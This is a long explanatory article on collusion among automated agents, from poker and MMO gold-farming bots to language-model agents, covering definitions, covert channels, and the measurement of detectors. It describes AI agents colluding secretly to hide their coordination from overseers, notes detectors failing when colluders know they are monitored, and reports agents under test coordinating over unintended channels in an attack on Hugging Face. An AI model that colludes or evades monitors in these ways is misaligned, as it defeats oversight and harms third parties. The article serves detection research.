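# Collusion among automated agents as a security threat

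## What collusion is, and how its detection is measured

Collusion among automated agents is deliberate cooperation between programs that harms other participants in a shared system or defeats the purpose of its operator. An automated agent is any program that chooses its own actions in such a system. Examples include scripted bots in online games and agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Economists and lawyers have long studied the human version, in which firms agree to keep prices high.

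Suppose two of the three players at a poker table are bots that pool their winnings. Whenever one bot raises, the other raises again, whatever cards it holds. The third player must then match two raises instead of one to stay in the hand, so that player folds more often and the bots collect the pot. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) use this example in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* to explain why collusion is hard to police. Every raise is legal, so a referee who checked the moves one at a time would find nothing wrong.

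The two bots form a coalition, the set of agents that collude in a given case. They also need a channel, which is any means of passing information between them, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. Here the channel is the betting, which the whole table can see. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* more narrowly, as an unintended or unauthorised channel that two cooperating entities use to transfer information against the security policy but within their own access rights. The legal raise is similar in that neither bot does anything it lacks permission to do. A monitor is the person or program that watches the agents and may raise an alarm.

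### Behaviour that resembles collusion

Two agents that divide up a programming job over a private channel may be doing what their operator wants. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling such cooperation from harmful collusion, and they warn that penalizing all coordination would discourage useful cooperation too. Private communication alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built simulated committees to test detectors. In some committees, agents have a private channel and an honest reason to use it, so a detector that flags those agents is detecting private communication rather than collusion.

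A single party can cheat, as when a bot reads its opponents' cards from the game's memory. Game researchers differ on how to distinguish cheating from collusion. Mazrooei and colleagues define cheating as using actions or information that the game does not allow, so two players who show each other their cards are cheating, while two who only coordinate their raises are colluding. Laasonen and Smed, in *Soft Play Detection in Shooter Games Using Hit Matrix Analysis*, describe soft play, in which players deliberately go easy on each other, as both cheating and collusion. For a study of security threats, it is more practical to define collusion broadly enough to include card-sharing, which also takes two parties and harms a third.

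In a hijacking, one attacker takes over several agents, for instance by planting instructions in a document they all read. The agents may then act in concert without knowing of one another, because the attacker coordinates them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) puts cooperating, compromised and badly orchestrated agents into a single threat model. This suits the paper's purpose of finding permissions that become dangerous in combination, whoever combines them, but it suits detection less well. Mohsin and Rahman note that the attacks used to test AcMAS, a published detector, come from a harmful system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) or from injected messages. Success against injected messages is evidence about hijacking and may not carry over to agents that agree among themselves.

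Tacit coordination is similar behaviour without any agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that after German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed.

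### Competing definitions

Researchers who study games define collusion by who gains and who loses. Mazrooei and colleagues require two or more parties who deliberately cooperate to the detriment of the others. Laasonen, Knuutila and Smed (2012), in *Eliciting Collusion Features*, add secrecy, and speak of covert cooperation between a game's participants. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the idea of gain and loss into a formula. Suppose the agents switch from one set of strategies, π, to another, π′. Let C be a group of at least two colluders, V a separate group of at least one victim, and U an agent's expected payoff. The switch is weakly collusive if

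Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j in C, and Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i in V.

It is strongly collusive if both sets of strategies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. The formula leaves out secrecy and intent, on the grounds that the victims suffer the same harm with or without them.

Work on language-model agents shifted the emphasis to the overseer. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and call it secret when the agents also conceal the true nature of their interaction from oversight. In their formal model, agents have a reason to hide collusion when an overseer punishes what it notices, because they keep the gain and avoid the penalty. They stress that secret collusion does not require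 intent to deceive, since training towards a badly specified objective can produce it.

A third definition is based on the group's stated goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of language-model agents that try to maximise a joint score. A coalition of two or more agents colludes if its choices leave that score at least a set amount below what the team reaches in normal operation. This shortfall is called the regret.

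These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose four agents would each get 25 points from sharing out work worth 100, but two of them arrange to take the best jobs. Those two finish with 35 points each, and the others get 15 each. This is collusion by the test of gain and loss, but it is secret collusion only if the two disguised the arrangement from the overseer. The team's total is still 100, so the regret is zero, and by that measure there was no collusion.

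Nakamura and colleagues tested such coalitions, which they call covert, in a simulated hospital. When the coalition included the agent in charge of shared resources, overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team (0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), while coalition members usually did better than everyone else. To detect such coalitions, the researchers also compare members' regret with that of non-members. They also tested coalitions that set out to damage the team at their own expense. When these included the same agent, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. They would not count as collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' formula, because no colluder benefits.

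Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, raise a different objection to the formula. It assumes that each agent has a known payoff, but language models may have no consistent preferences to measure. They point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents under test at OpenAI coordinated over channels nobody had intended them to have. None of the agents ended up worse off, and the victim was an outside company that was not a player with a payoff in the "game".

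Rose and colleagues' own definition has two parts. Two or more agents must have communicated, even if only through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions, and all of them must then take a harmful action. The operator or another outside party decides what counts as harmful. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents would not have taken those actions without the messages, but a real incident can seldom be rerun with a message removed. They therefore settle for correlation, which risks including agents that communicated about one matter and independently did harm in another.

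None of these definitions fits every setting. Regret on a joint total, for example, is no use in poker, where winnings and losses always sum to zero. A definition that accepts either harm to other participants or defeat of the operator's purpose covers both covert and self-sacrificing coalitions. The word "deliberate" remains awkward because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, it is hard to ascribe intent to something as basic as a trading algorithm. In practice, evidence of intent has to come from the agents' instructions, their messages to each other, or a pattern of play that makes sense only as a joint plan.

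### Specifying an attack

A claim that a method "detects collusion" means little without an attack model, which specifies who colludes, through what channel, for what gain, and what the monitor can see. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar scheme that records an attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence.

Identifying which agents are colluding is hard because the monitor may not know how many to look for. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more, which is 247 for eight agents and over a million for twenty. Nakamura and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that the auditor knows the members. This is reasonable in an experiment where the auditor planted the colluders, but the operator of a live system does not know who they are.

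Colluders do not always need a hidden channel. The survey describes collusion through openly truthful statements, in which each message is correct and harmless by itself and the agents coordinate only through the sequence of messages. A tool that searches text for concealed codes cannot detect this collusion because there are no such codes to find.

The colluders' gain determines what traces an attack leaves in the outcome, such as lopsided winnings, a suspicious vote or a drop in the team's score. What the monitor can see varies most. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that read only the messages from those that can also inspect each agent's internal state. Either kind may be passive or may inject its own messages, and a monitor with access to internal states may also alter those states.

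Three of the experiments answer the four questions quite differently:

| | Poker bots (Mazrooei and colleagues) | Committees (Mohsin and Rahman) | Hospital teams (Nakamura and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who colludes | A pair, whenever both sit at the same table | From one agent to all but one, in groups of three to eight; the monitor does not know how many | Two or more agents, known to the auditor |
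| Channel | The betting, with strategies worked out beforehand | Public debate, plus a private channel if there are at least two colluders | A shared channel and usually a secret one |
| Gain | Joint winnings | A vote for the option that the evidence does not support | The coalition's own reward, or damage to the team |
| What the monitor sees | Every action and every card | Public messages and internal states, but neither the private channel nor the agents' instructions | Messages and actions |

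Mohsin and Rahman's committees allow a "coalition" of one, which the other definitions would class as a lone saboteur.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each agent or group a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of collusion cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold to flag at most 1% of honest episodes and report recall at that threshold.

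AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random collusion case above a random honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. For example, suppose two colluding groups score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest groups score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The colluding group scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a colluding group with an honest one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

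A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many colluders in practice. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment on detectors that read models' internal states, in which the colluding agents knew about the monitoring. The detectors still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. This happens when colluders' scores fall below the threshold but stay above most honest agents' scores.

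The rarity of collusion causes more trouble than any of this. Suppose 50 of 100,000 groups collude, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 45 of the colluding groups and about 1,000 of the 99,950 others, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. If the detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is still 0.945, which would look impressive in a results table.

In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share p of groups that collude, the share of alarms that are right is

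r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, f decides almost everything. Perfect recall would lift the 4% only to 5%, whereas cutting false alarms changes the picture:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent groups flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 82% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the limiting factor is the false-alarm rate.

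Low false-alarm rates are also difficult to measure. With 40 honest test cases, a single false alarm makes the rate 2.5%. Mohsin and Rahman make a related point about one part of Rose and colleagues' benchmark, which reports recall at 1% false alarms from at most a few dozen honest episodes. A detector will also look better than it is if it is tested only on honest groups with nothing suspicious about them. Mohsin and Rahman's honest cases include agents that refuse an instruction to collude and groups under open pressure to choose the cheaper option. Recall is also ambiguous, since it may count every attempt at collusion or only the successful ones, and the monitor may reach its verdict before or after the harm.

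If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time it checks an honest group's conversation, 100 independent checks give a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Rose and colleagues address this with a method from sequential statistics. The monitor keeps a running product of likelihood ratios, each measuring how much better a new observation fits collusion than honest behaviour. The product starts at 1 and, if the group is honest and the monitor's model of honest behaviour is correct, stays there on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1% over the whole conversation, but the monitor takes longer to detect real collusion.

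The detector whose alarms are right 4% of the time is still useful. An investigator who opened files at random would find collusion in one group out of 2,000, while one who followed the alarms would find it in about one out of 23. Mazrooei and colleagues derive their poker scores from what they call collusion tables. They offer the scores to help human investigators decide which pairs to examine first, but the scores do not establish that any pair is guilty.

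## Collusion in online games: the first accounts of the threat and how bots profit

The first security research on collusion in online games concerned human players rather than bots. In 2003 Jeff Yan published *Security Design in Online Games*, which examined cheating in online contract bridge. *A Systematic Classification of Cheating in Online Games* (Yan and Randell, 2005) extended that work to many kinds of game.

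Four people play bridge as two partnerships. Each player holds 13 of the 52 cards, and partners may inform each other about their hands only through their bids and the cards they play. Online, partners in separate homes can break this rule by reading out their cards over the telephone or typing them into an instant messenger. After an opponent leads the first card of a deal, one player lays their hand face up on the table, so that opponent knows where 26 of the cards are. The other 26 could be divided between the remaining two players in 10,400,600 ways, but a telephone call from the opponent's partner can reveal exactly who holds which cards.

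### Why fairness became a security goal

Yan and Randell define cheating as any behaviour that gives a player an advantage, or achieves a target, that the player is not supposed to have. What is allowed depends on the game's rules or the operator's discretion. They list 15 forms of cheating and classify each by the vulnerability it exploits, the kind of failure it causes and who commits it. Collusion takes at least two players and results in a theft of information or a breach of fairness. They attribute the vulnerability to the game's design, because the designers did not foresee the situation or chose not to consider it. This is somewhat unfair to designers of bridge software, who cannot control whether players talk by telephone.

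Computer security traditionally has four aims: confidentiality (preventing unauthorised disclosure of information), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to it), availability (ensuring that nobody can wrongly withhold it) and authenticity (ensuring that remote users are who they claim to be). Bridge players who read out their cards breach confidentiality. Yan and Randell also describe "win trading" in the strategy game StarCraft, in which two players climbed the rankings by taking turns to lose to each other. This made the rankings wrong without breaching any of the four aims, since both players were genuine account holders, the software recorded every result correctly, and nobody saw a secret or lost access to the game. Yan and Randell therefore added fairness between players as a fifth aim.

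They went further and proposed viewing all security in games in terms of fairness, since the other failures also give someone an unfair advantage. That makes the idea less informative, because it nearly restates their definition of cheating. Webb and Soh (2008), in *A Survey on Network Game Cheats and P2P Solutions*, criticise the taxonomy on different grounds. They say it lacks structure, and they drop six of its 15 forms, such as password theft, as general security problems that have little to do with games. They also describe a rival scheme by Neumann and colleagues with only three categories: confidentiality, integrity and availability. However, its version of integrity requires that a cheater cannot change the state of the game "unfairly", so it also depends on the concept of fairness.

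Win trading remains a good argument for the fifth aim, because an operator could pass every conventional security test and still have rankings full of colluders.

### What the early accounts assumed

The colluders in Yan and Randell's examples are people. The bridge players among them talk outside the game, so the operator's records contain their play but not their conversation.

The taxonomy lists programs under a separate heading, "exploiting machine intelligence". The typical offender is a lone chess player who secretly runs a strong chess program and copies its moves. Yan and Randell thought that the danger depended on the state of AI in each game. They wrote that online Go players had nothing to worry about because an amateur could easily beat the best Go program. This was no longer true by 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

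A cheat can fall into several of the taxonomy's categories. In what Yan and Randell call the Pogo cheat, two dishonest players jointly abused a voting procedure, which counts as collusion, abuse of procedure and exploitation of a loophole. Two cooperating bots would likewise count as both collusion and machine intelligence. The paper has no example of this, though one already existed. Murdoch and Zieliński report in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* (2004) that their colluding programs won a university contest at the board game Connect-4.

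Discovering cheating also often depended on people. Yan and Randell describe a Go player who quietly removes an opponent's live stones while the two are clearing the board for scoring, which they say a weak opponent may not notice. An opponent who does notice can complain to the operator. Bridge players who secretly tell each other their cards give their victims much less to complain about, because every bid and card they play is legal.

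Webb and Soh list the countermeasures that Yan proposed in 2003, including webcams to watch the players, disabling chat, tracking players' ranks, auditing game logs and detecting collusion with AI. They object that these methods are specific to particular games and cannot stop sufficiently motivated players. In bridge, for example, partners can still talk by telephone when chat is disabled, and a webcam pointed at a player's face does not show a second screen. A rapid rise in rank could also come from practice, and an auditor who reads the logs still has to tell a lucky guess from one informed by the partner's cards.

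Yan and Randell agreed that the usual preventive measures work badly in bridge and concluded that detection with AI techniques was essential. Yan followed with a detection rule in 2010. Webb and Soh were more pessimistic, calling collusion "effectively undetectable". Their verdict is most plausible for schemes in which colluders exchange only information, through a channel the operator cannot see. Other schemes move points or money through the game itself, where the operator keeps a record.

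### What bots add to each scheme

Two people who want to collude must find each other, trust each other and agree on how to split the proceeds. Someone who runs two bots has none of these problems. One program can read both bots' hands without a phone call, and the bots can play at any hour. If the game's operator bans one account, the owner can open another. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil accounts. The other players unknowingly face a coalition, as they would with human colluders.

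**Shared hidden cards.** Colluders tell each other which cards they hold, at the other players' expense. The value of this information varies greatly between games. In bridge it can reveal the whole deal, as the telephone call showed, but in poker it is often worth much less. Suppose a player in Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, holds two hearts, sees two more among the three community cards, and needs a fifth for a flush. Nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the next card has a 19% chance of being a heart. If a partner reveals two hearts, the chance falls to 16% (7 in 45), and if the partner has none, it rises to 20% (9 in 45). An edge this small takes many hands to produce a reliable profit, which suits a program better than a person.

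In action games, colluders can share what they know about the map. Laasonen and Smed mention earlier experiments on players who pooled what each could see and on players who blocked others' way.

Poker players use the term "chip dumping" for deliberately losing chips to a partner, for example by betting heavily on a worthless hand and then folding. At a cash table, the other players may lose nothing in that hand, so a referee who looks only for victims at the table may see no harm. In a tournament, the partner can use the larger stack to knock out other players. If the chips came from a stolen account, its owner bears the loss, and the transfer makes the money somewhat harder to trace to the thief. A bot owner can also dump chips to move winnings out of an account before the site bans it.

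In **win trading**, colluders exchange victories at the expense of the honest players they overtake. Webb and Soh describe the same practice in Warcraft II, another strategy game, and blame it on a flaw in the ranking system. One of their two remedies is to count losses as well as wins. If a loss subtracts as many points as a win adds, two players who take turns losing will finish 100 games with the scores they started with. This does not stop an owner who is willing to sacrifice an account, because one bot can lose all 100 games while the other climbs, and the owner can then discard the losing account.

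The second remedy is to assign opponents at random, which Webb and Soh say works only if the pool of players is large. Even then, it is much weaker against a large bot ring than against a pair of friends. In a pool of 1,000, a player with one partner has a 1 in 999 chance of meeting that partner in any given game. If one owner has 100 bots in that pool, each has about a 10% chance of meeting another.

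**Soft play.** Colluders who go easy on each other exchange restraint, and the remaining players absorb the attacks. Laasonen and Smed measured the benefit in Pakuhaku, a simple game with eight simulated players who race to collect pills. Players can shoot each other, and a hit freezes the target for ten turns, so colluders who spare each other lose less time. Laasonen and Smed report the average difference in wins between colluders and the rest over 50 games. Those averages imply the following totals for the colluders:

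| Setting | Wins by two colluders (fair share 12.5) | Wins by three colluders (fair share 18.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, one strategy | 22 | 28 |
| Mixed skill and strategies | 15 | 23 |
| Mixed, and colluders sometimes shoot each other | 11 | 18 |

Only the totals in the first row are clearly larger than luck would explain in 50 games. Differences in skill and strategy removed more than half of the colluders' advantage, and half-hearted soft play gained them no extra wins. The experiment also left out other ways of cooperating that real colluders could add.

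Collusion can also disable defences against other kinds of cheating. In some games without a central server, the players' machines check one another's moves. Webb and Soh explain that one such defence trusts the consensus of several unaffiliated machines, and that colluders could bias the vote. If one owner controls 20% of the machines in a large game and the software picks five at random for each check, the owner will have a majority in about 6% of checks. In those checks, the owner can approve an illegal move or reject a legal one, and any honest player may be the victim.

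### Farming groups

Bots have colluded on the largest documented scale in massively multiplayer online role-playing games. Thousands of players share a persistent world, where they earn game money and equipment by killing monsters and gathering materials. Progress is slow by design. According to *You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016), the designers of the Korean game Lineage meant players to spend three hours a day for three and a half years, or about 3,800 hours, to reach the top ranks. Some players would rather pay real money than spend that much time.

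Gold farming groups supply them. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) describes such a group as users who run many copies of the game on many machines to collect virtual goods efficiently. Lee and colleagues found that most of the bot accounts banned in the games they studied had played for more than 130 hours a week. At that rate, a bot plays 3,800 hours in about seven months.

Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017) worked out how these groups divide the labour in *Crime Scene Reconstruction*. They analysed three months of 2010 trading records from one of the 17 servers of AION, a game with about 3.4 million subscribers. Most members of a group are gold farmers, which hunt monsters and harvest materials all day. They give their items to merchants, which sell them for game money. Farmers and merchants both pass their game money to bankers, which do not play the game. The bankers hold this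 money and sell it to ordinary players for real money.

The members give each other these goods for nothing. Ordinary players give presents to a few friends, whereas a banker receives gifts from many characters. In the first month, gifts of money made up only 1.9% of the trades that Kwon and colleagues analysed but 62% of the money that changed hands. Lee and colleagues found another sign of the same arrangement. Banned accounts played far longer than other players but owned less, because they handed over their earnings as soon as they had accumulated a moderate amount.

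To find the groups, Kwon and colleagues first applied strict rules about gifts and other trading habits, which identified 555 characters. They then added characters that used neighbouring internet addresses and had traded with these suspects, bringing the total to 2,811, or 9.5% of the characters in the trading network. Over the full three months they counted 3,725 farmers, 76 bankers and 17 merchants in 49 groups, the largest of which had 590 members. The boundaries between groups are uncertain because members counted as one group if they shared a range of internet addresses, so an owner with machines in two cities could appear as two groups.

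As a check, they applied the same method starting from characters the operator had already banned. It returned 692 characters, of which 601 (87%) were on the ban list. The other 91 may have been innocent players or group members the operator had missed.

Some farming groups hired cheap labour to do the bots' repetitive work by hand, partly because human players are harder to detect. The division of roles is the same with bots or people, and a group can replace bots with people when detection improves.

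Bots also cooperate while they hunt. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, studied AION over almost the same months. Of the 49,739 characters that played for more than three hours, 7,702 were on the operator's list of bots. Some of these bots formed parties, the game's term for temporary teams, in which they protected each other from monsters and earned money faster. For 80% of the bots, the average party lasted more than 4 hours 10 minutes, while for 80% of human players it lasted less than 2 hours 20 minutes, about as long as a difficult mission takes.

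Like the raises of two colluding poker bots, parties and presents are within the rules, but their combined effect is harmful. Bots clear areas of monsters and materials before other players can reach them. The extra money causes inflation, and customers who pay to advance get through the game's content quickly and shorten its commercial life. Thousands of unconnected bots would do much of the same damage, but the group structure also protects the proceeds, since the accounts most likely to be banned hold little of value.

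### The money and the bans

Estimates of the profits are rough. Kwon and colleagues put the assets of the smallest group at more than $12,000 in a month and those of the largest at more than $107,000, which they extrapolate to $1,284,000 a year. Yet they value all the trades in their network for the first month at only $100,593. Even if each of the 49 groups had only as much as the smallest, their combined assets would be more than $588,000. Assets and trades are different quantities, but the paper does not explain the gap, so the amounts for individual groups deserve little weight.

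PC Gamer's *North Korea deploys squad of MMO gold farmers to fund regime* relays a New York Times report on five arrests in South Korea. According to the Seoul police, a team of 30 young hackers used an "army of bots" to collect game money in Lineage and similar games, and sold it to players. The police estimated that the team took in $6 million in two years, or about $100,000 per hacker per year, and said that part of the profit went to Pyongyang. These were allegations at the time of the arrests, not court findings.

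Lee and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Edward Castronova that bots indirectly cost the operator of World of Warcraft about $18 million a year in customer service, enforcement and lost revenue. But in games that charge a subscription, farming accounts that log in every day also provide reliable income, and Kwon and colleagues treat this as a reason to ban as few accounts as possible.

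The operator of AION carried out ten rounds of mass bans in the 12 weeks that Kwon and colleagues observed, with limited success. The groups shrank but survived, and some suspended recruitment until a round was over. They added about 100 new characters a week, and Kwon and colleagues infer that they also used stolen accounts and spare ones registered in advance. Earlier bans had encouraged identity theft, because farmers needed other people's details to open new accounts.

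Kwon and colleagues recommend banning the bankers instead. Bankers were only 2% of the members they found, and the operator can confiscate a banker's holdings along with the account. They report that when the operator adopted this policy, it banned far fewer characters and seized considerably more money, but they give no figures and no comparison with a server that kept the old policy. Their argument also depends on groups continuing to keep their savings in a few accounts, and they observed groups moving their money stores in response to bans.

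A group could also change how it moves money. Kwon and colleagues left out trades made through shops and agents, which farming groups seldom used at the time. Buying a worthless item at a high price would transfer money just as effectively as a gift, but would look like a sale. *Trading Behind-the-Scene* (2021) examines a farming network that operated through a mobile game's auction house.

The bot business has continued. Lee and colleagues deployed their own detection system in Lineage in February 2015, which led the operator to ban more than 15,000 bot users. *Botting industry in online multiplayer games* (Annila, Saari and Rintala, 2026), an article published in May 2026 by a Finnish university of applied sciences, describes bots that run on rented cloud servers and supply a grey market in game goods. If each bot can have a different internet address, rented servers would also weaken a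 method that identifies groups by their addresses.

Human players still collude, too. In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (2022), Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, some of them staff of the publisher Electronic Arts, study matches in which rival teams secretly cooperate. They consider the player population too large for a game's designers to find the colluders by hand.

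## Detecting colluders from game records

In face-to-face bridge tournaments, a committee of experts looks for partners who exchange secret information. It searches the complete record of play for bids and leads that a player's own cards cannot explain. In *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, Yan (2010) challenged AI researchers to write software that does this as well as a master player. Online operators still depended largely on tips from players, because prevention works badly online and committees are too slow and expensive to review thousands of games a day. But when partners secretly talk by telephone, the call changes their decisions, which the operator has on record.

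### Moves that a player's own cards cannot explain

Suppose someone plays every deal twice, once with only the information the rules allow and once also knowing their partner's cards. If their decisions are always the same, Yan sees no grounds for an accusation. If they differ, some of a colluder's decisions will make sense only with the extra information, and a program can search for those.

Let H be the set of actions that are reasonable for an honest player at some point in the game, and let K be the set that is reasonable for a player who also knows the partner's cards. The actual action α is suspicious if

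α ∈ K and α ∉ H.

Both conditions matter, because an action in neither set is just a bad one. Yan suggested applying the rule first to the final contract, the opening lead and the penalty double, where online cheats often exploit their advantage.

Yan's example of a suspicious contract comes from a real online session. North and South were partners and held these cards:

| | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
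|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A K J 6 4 3 | 9 2 | 7 5 | K Q 3 |
| South | Q 5 2 | 8 6 4 | A J 10 8 6 | 5 4 |

South passed, West bid one heart, North doubled and East raised to two hearts. South then bid two spades, a promise to win eight of the 13 tricks with spades as trumps, and everyone else passed.

North doubles to ask South for their best suit. West's bid shows at least five hearts and East's raise at least three. South holds three more, so North can have no more than two and should have length in the other suits. South's best suit is clearly diamonds, so the only bid in H is three diamonds. A player who could see both hands would know that the partnership held nine spades, including the ace, king, queen and jack, so the only bid in K is two spades. South bid two spades while holding only three.

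Yan concedes that North's double was a poor choice, but South had no honest way of knowing that. The set H is perhaps too small, though. South could have passed, since East's bid had removed any duty to answer the double. A player reluctant to promise nine tricks in diamonds might also have gambled on eight in spades. A program that accepts more such choices as honest raises fewer false alarms but misses more colluders.

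The rule for penalty doubles counts tricks. A double raises the penalty if the opponents fail to make their contract, and the defenders need 8 − n tricks to defeat a contract at level n. A double is suspicious if the player could expect fewer tricks than that from their own hand and the bidding, but the partnership's two hands together should provide enough. Against four hearts, for example, the defenders need four tricks. The rule would flag a player who doubles when they can expect only two and their partner holds the other two.

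### Luck, skill and evasion

A single suspicious bid proves very little, because it could be a lucky guess, a misclick or brilliant judgment. Yan therefore wanted to judge players over many games. If an honest player makes a lucky-looking choice once in 50 deals, that player will make about ten in 500, and 40 would be much harder to explain.

The program also needs the player's skill level, because a bid that is natural for a beginner may look bizarre from an expert. Rankings are an imperfect measure of skill. Yan notes that the American Contract Bridge League's masterpoints partly reflect how long and how often someone has played. The record must also include each partnership's bidding conventions, since the same double can have different meanings under different conventions.

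Skilled colluders who know the rule can disguise their collusion, and Yan expected some to remain undetectable. For example, they can act on secret information only when H contains several choices. If two opening leads are equally reasonable, a colluder can pick the one that suits the partner's hand every time without making a move outside H. Only the player's improbable success rate over many deals would reveal the collusion.

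A statistical approach suits such cases better. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) applies one to a bridge case about leads. Bridge forbids signals by sound, gesture or the way a player turns a card.

Yan did not build a detector. Bridge programs in 2010 did not consistently play at expert level, and imitating a human player's decisions is harder than playing well. A detector would also be hard to test, since cheats seldom confess. Yan proposed comparing the software's results with the judgments of human experts, or running a double-blind trial in which researchers ask some partnerships to cheat. Even a modest program might reduce the number of cases experts had to examine.

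### Collusion tables

Yan's rule needs a great deal of bridge knowledge. Mazrooei and colleagues wanted a method that would work in any game where players act in turn, without anyone having to describe in advance what collusion looks like. They measured how much each player's actions help or hurt everyone at the table.

Their method starts with a value function, an estimate of how much a player can expect to win from a given point in the game. Write Vⱼ for the value to player j. Whenever player k acts, Vⱼ may rise or fall. The effect of k on j in one hand is the sum of those changes:

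C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(after k's action) − Vⱼ(before k's action)], over all of k's actions.

If j expected to lose two chips before k raised and expects to win one afterwards, that raise adds 3 to C(j, k). The cards dealt also change the players' prospects, and these changes go into a separate column for chance. The result is a collusion table. Here is the example that Mazrooei and colleagues give for one hand with three players:

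| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Result of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

Each column sums to zero because one poker player's gain is another's loss. The published table has +2 for C's effect on A, but this must be a misprint, since both the column sum and the published scores require +1.

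The Total Impact score adds up everything that two players did for themselves and each other. For A and B it is

−3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12.

The Marginal Impact score compares how a player treats the partner with how the same player treats everyone else, and adds the two partners' results together. A's actions gained B 8 and cost C 5, a difference of 13. B's actions gained A 13 and cost C 7, a difference of 20. The score for A and B is therefore

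(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33.

At a larger table, the formula averages the effect on all the other players. The pair A and C scores −10 for Total Impact and −14 for Marginal Impact, and the pair B and C scores −14 and −19, so A and B are easily the most suspicious pair.

A and B lost this hand, and C won 30 chips thanks to cards worth 45. An investigator who looked only at winnings would have had no reason to suspect A and B. The table's main advantage is that it separates the effect of the cards from the effect of the players' decisions.

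The table's accuracy depends on its value function. Mazrooei and colleagues estimate the value of a position by assuming that all players follow one fixed strategy for the rest of the hand. In *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, a master's thesis on the same project, Mazrooei (2012) first tried a strategy in which everyone always calls (matches the current bet). In a match between two colluders and an honest player, the pair with the highest Total Impact score was one of the colluders and the honest player.

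The always-call strategy failed because real players also fold and raise. Those actions made the estimated values jump, which obscured the effects of collusion. In a match between three honest bots, the entries in the table ranged from −359 to +572 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards. With a value function based on competent play, the entries ranged from −1.6 to +1.1.

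### Bots trained to collude

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they trained computer players to collude. They used a small version of Texas hold'em with three players, two betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. Their training algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays against itself many times and gradually chooses more often the actions that would have done better in earlier games.

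Normally the algorithm tries to increase a player's own winnings, uᵢ. To produce a colluder, the researchers had it maximise

uᵢ + 0.9 × uⱼ,

where uⱼ is the partner's winnings. The colluders received no instructions about raising or folding and worked out their own ways of helping each other. Their value for the partner's money had to stay slightly below 1. At exactly 1, two colluders who had driven out the honest player would not care which of them won the pot, and would act at random.

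The paper puts the colluders' advantage over an honest opponent at 53.08 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This figure may come from the wrong row of a table, since Mazrooei gives 58.69 for a weight of 0.9 and 53.08 for a weight of 0.99. Either figure would earn the pair between five and six big blinds per 100 hands, enough for a steady profit. The gain depends heavily on where the colluders sit. In the thesis, colluding improved the pair's joint result by about 101 thousandths of a big blind per hand when they were first and third to act, but by only 17 when first and second.

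The full population had 14 agents, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Weak agents treated many different hands as if they were the same. The seven types were:

- two colluders, A and B, who cooperated whenever they sat at the same table and otherwise played honestly
- an honest player
- a defender, who switched to a protective strategy when playing against the two colluders
- a paranoid player, who always used the protective strategy
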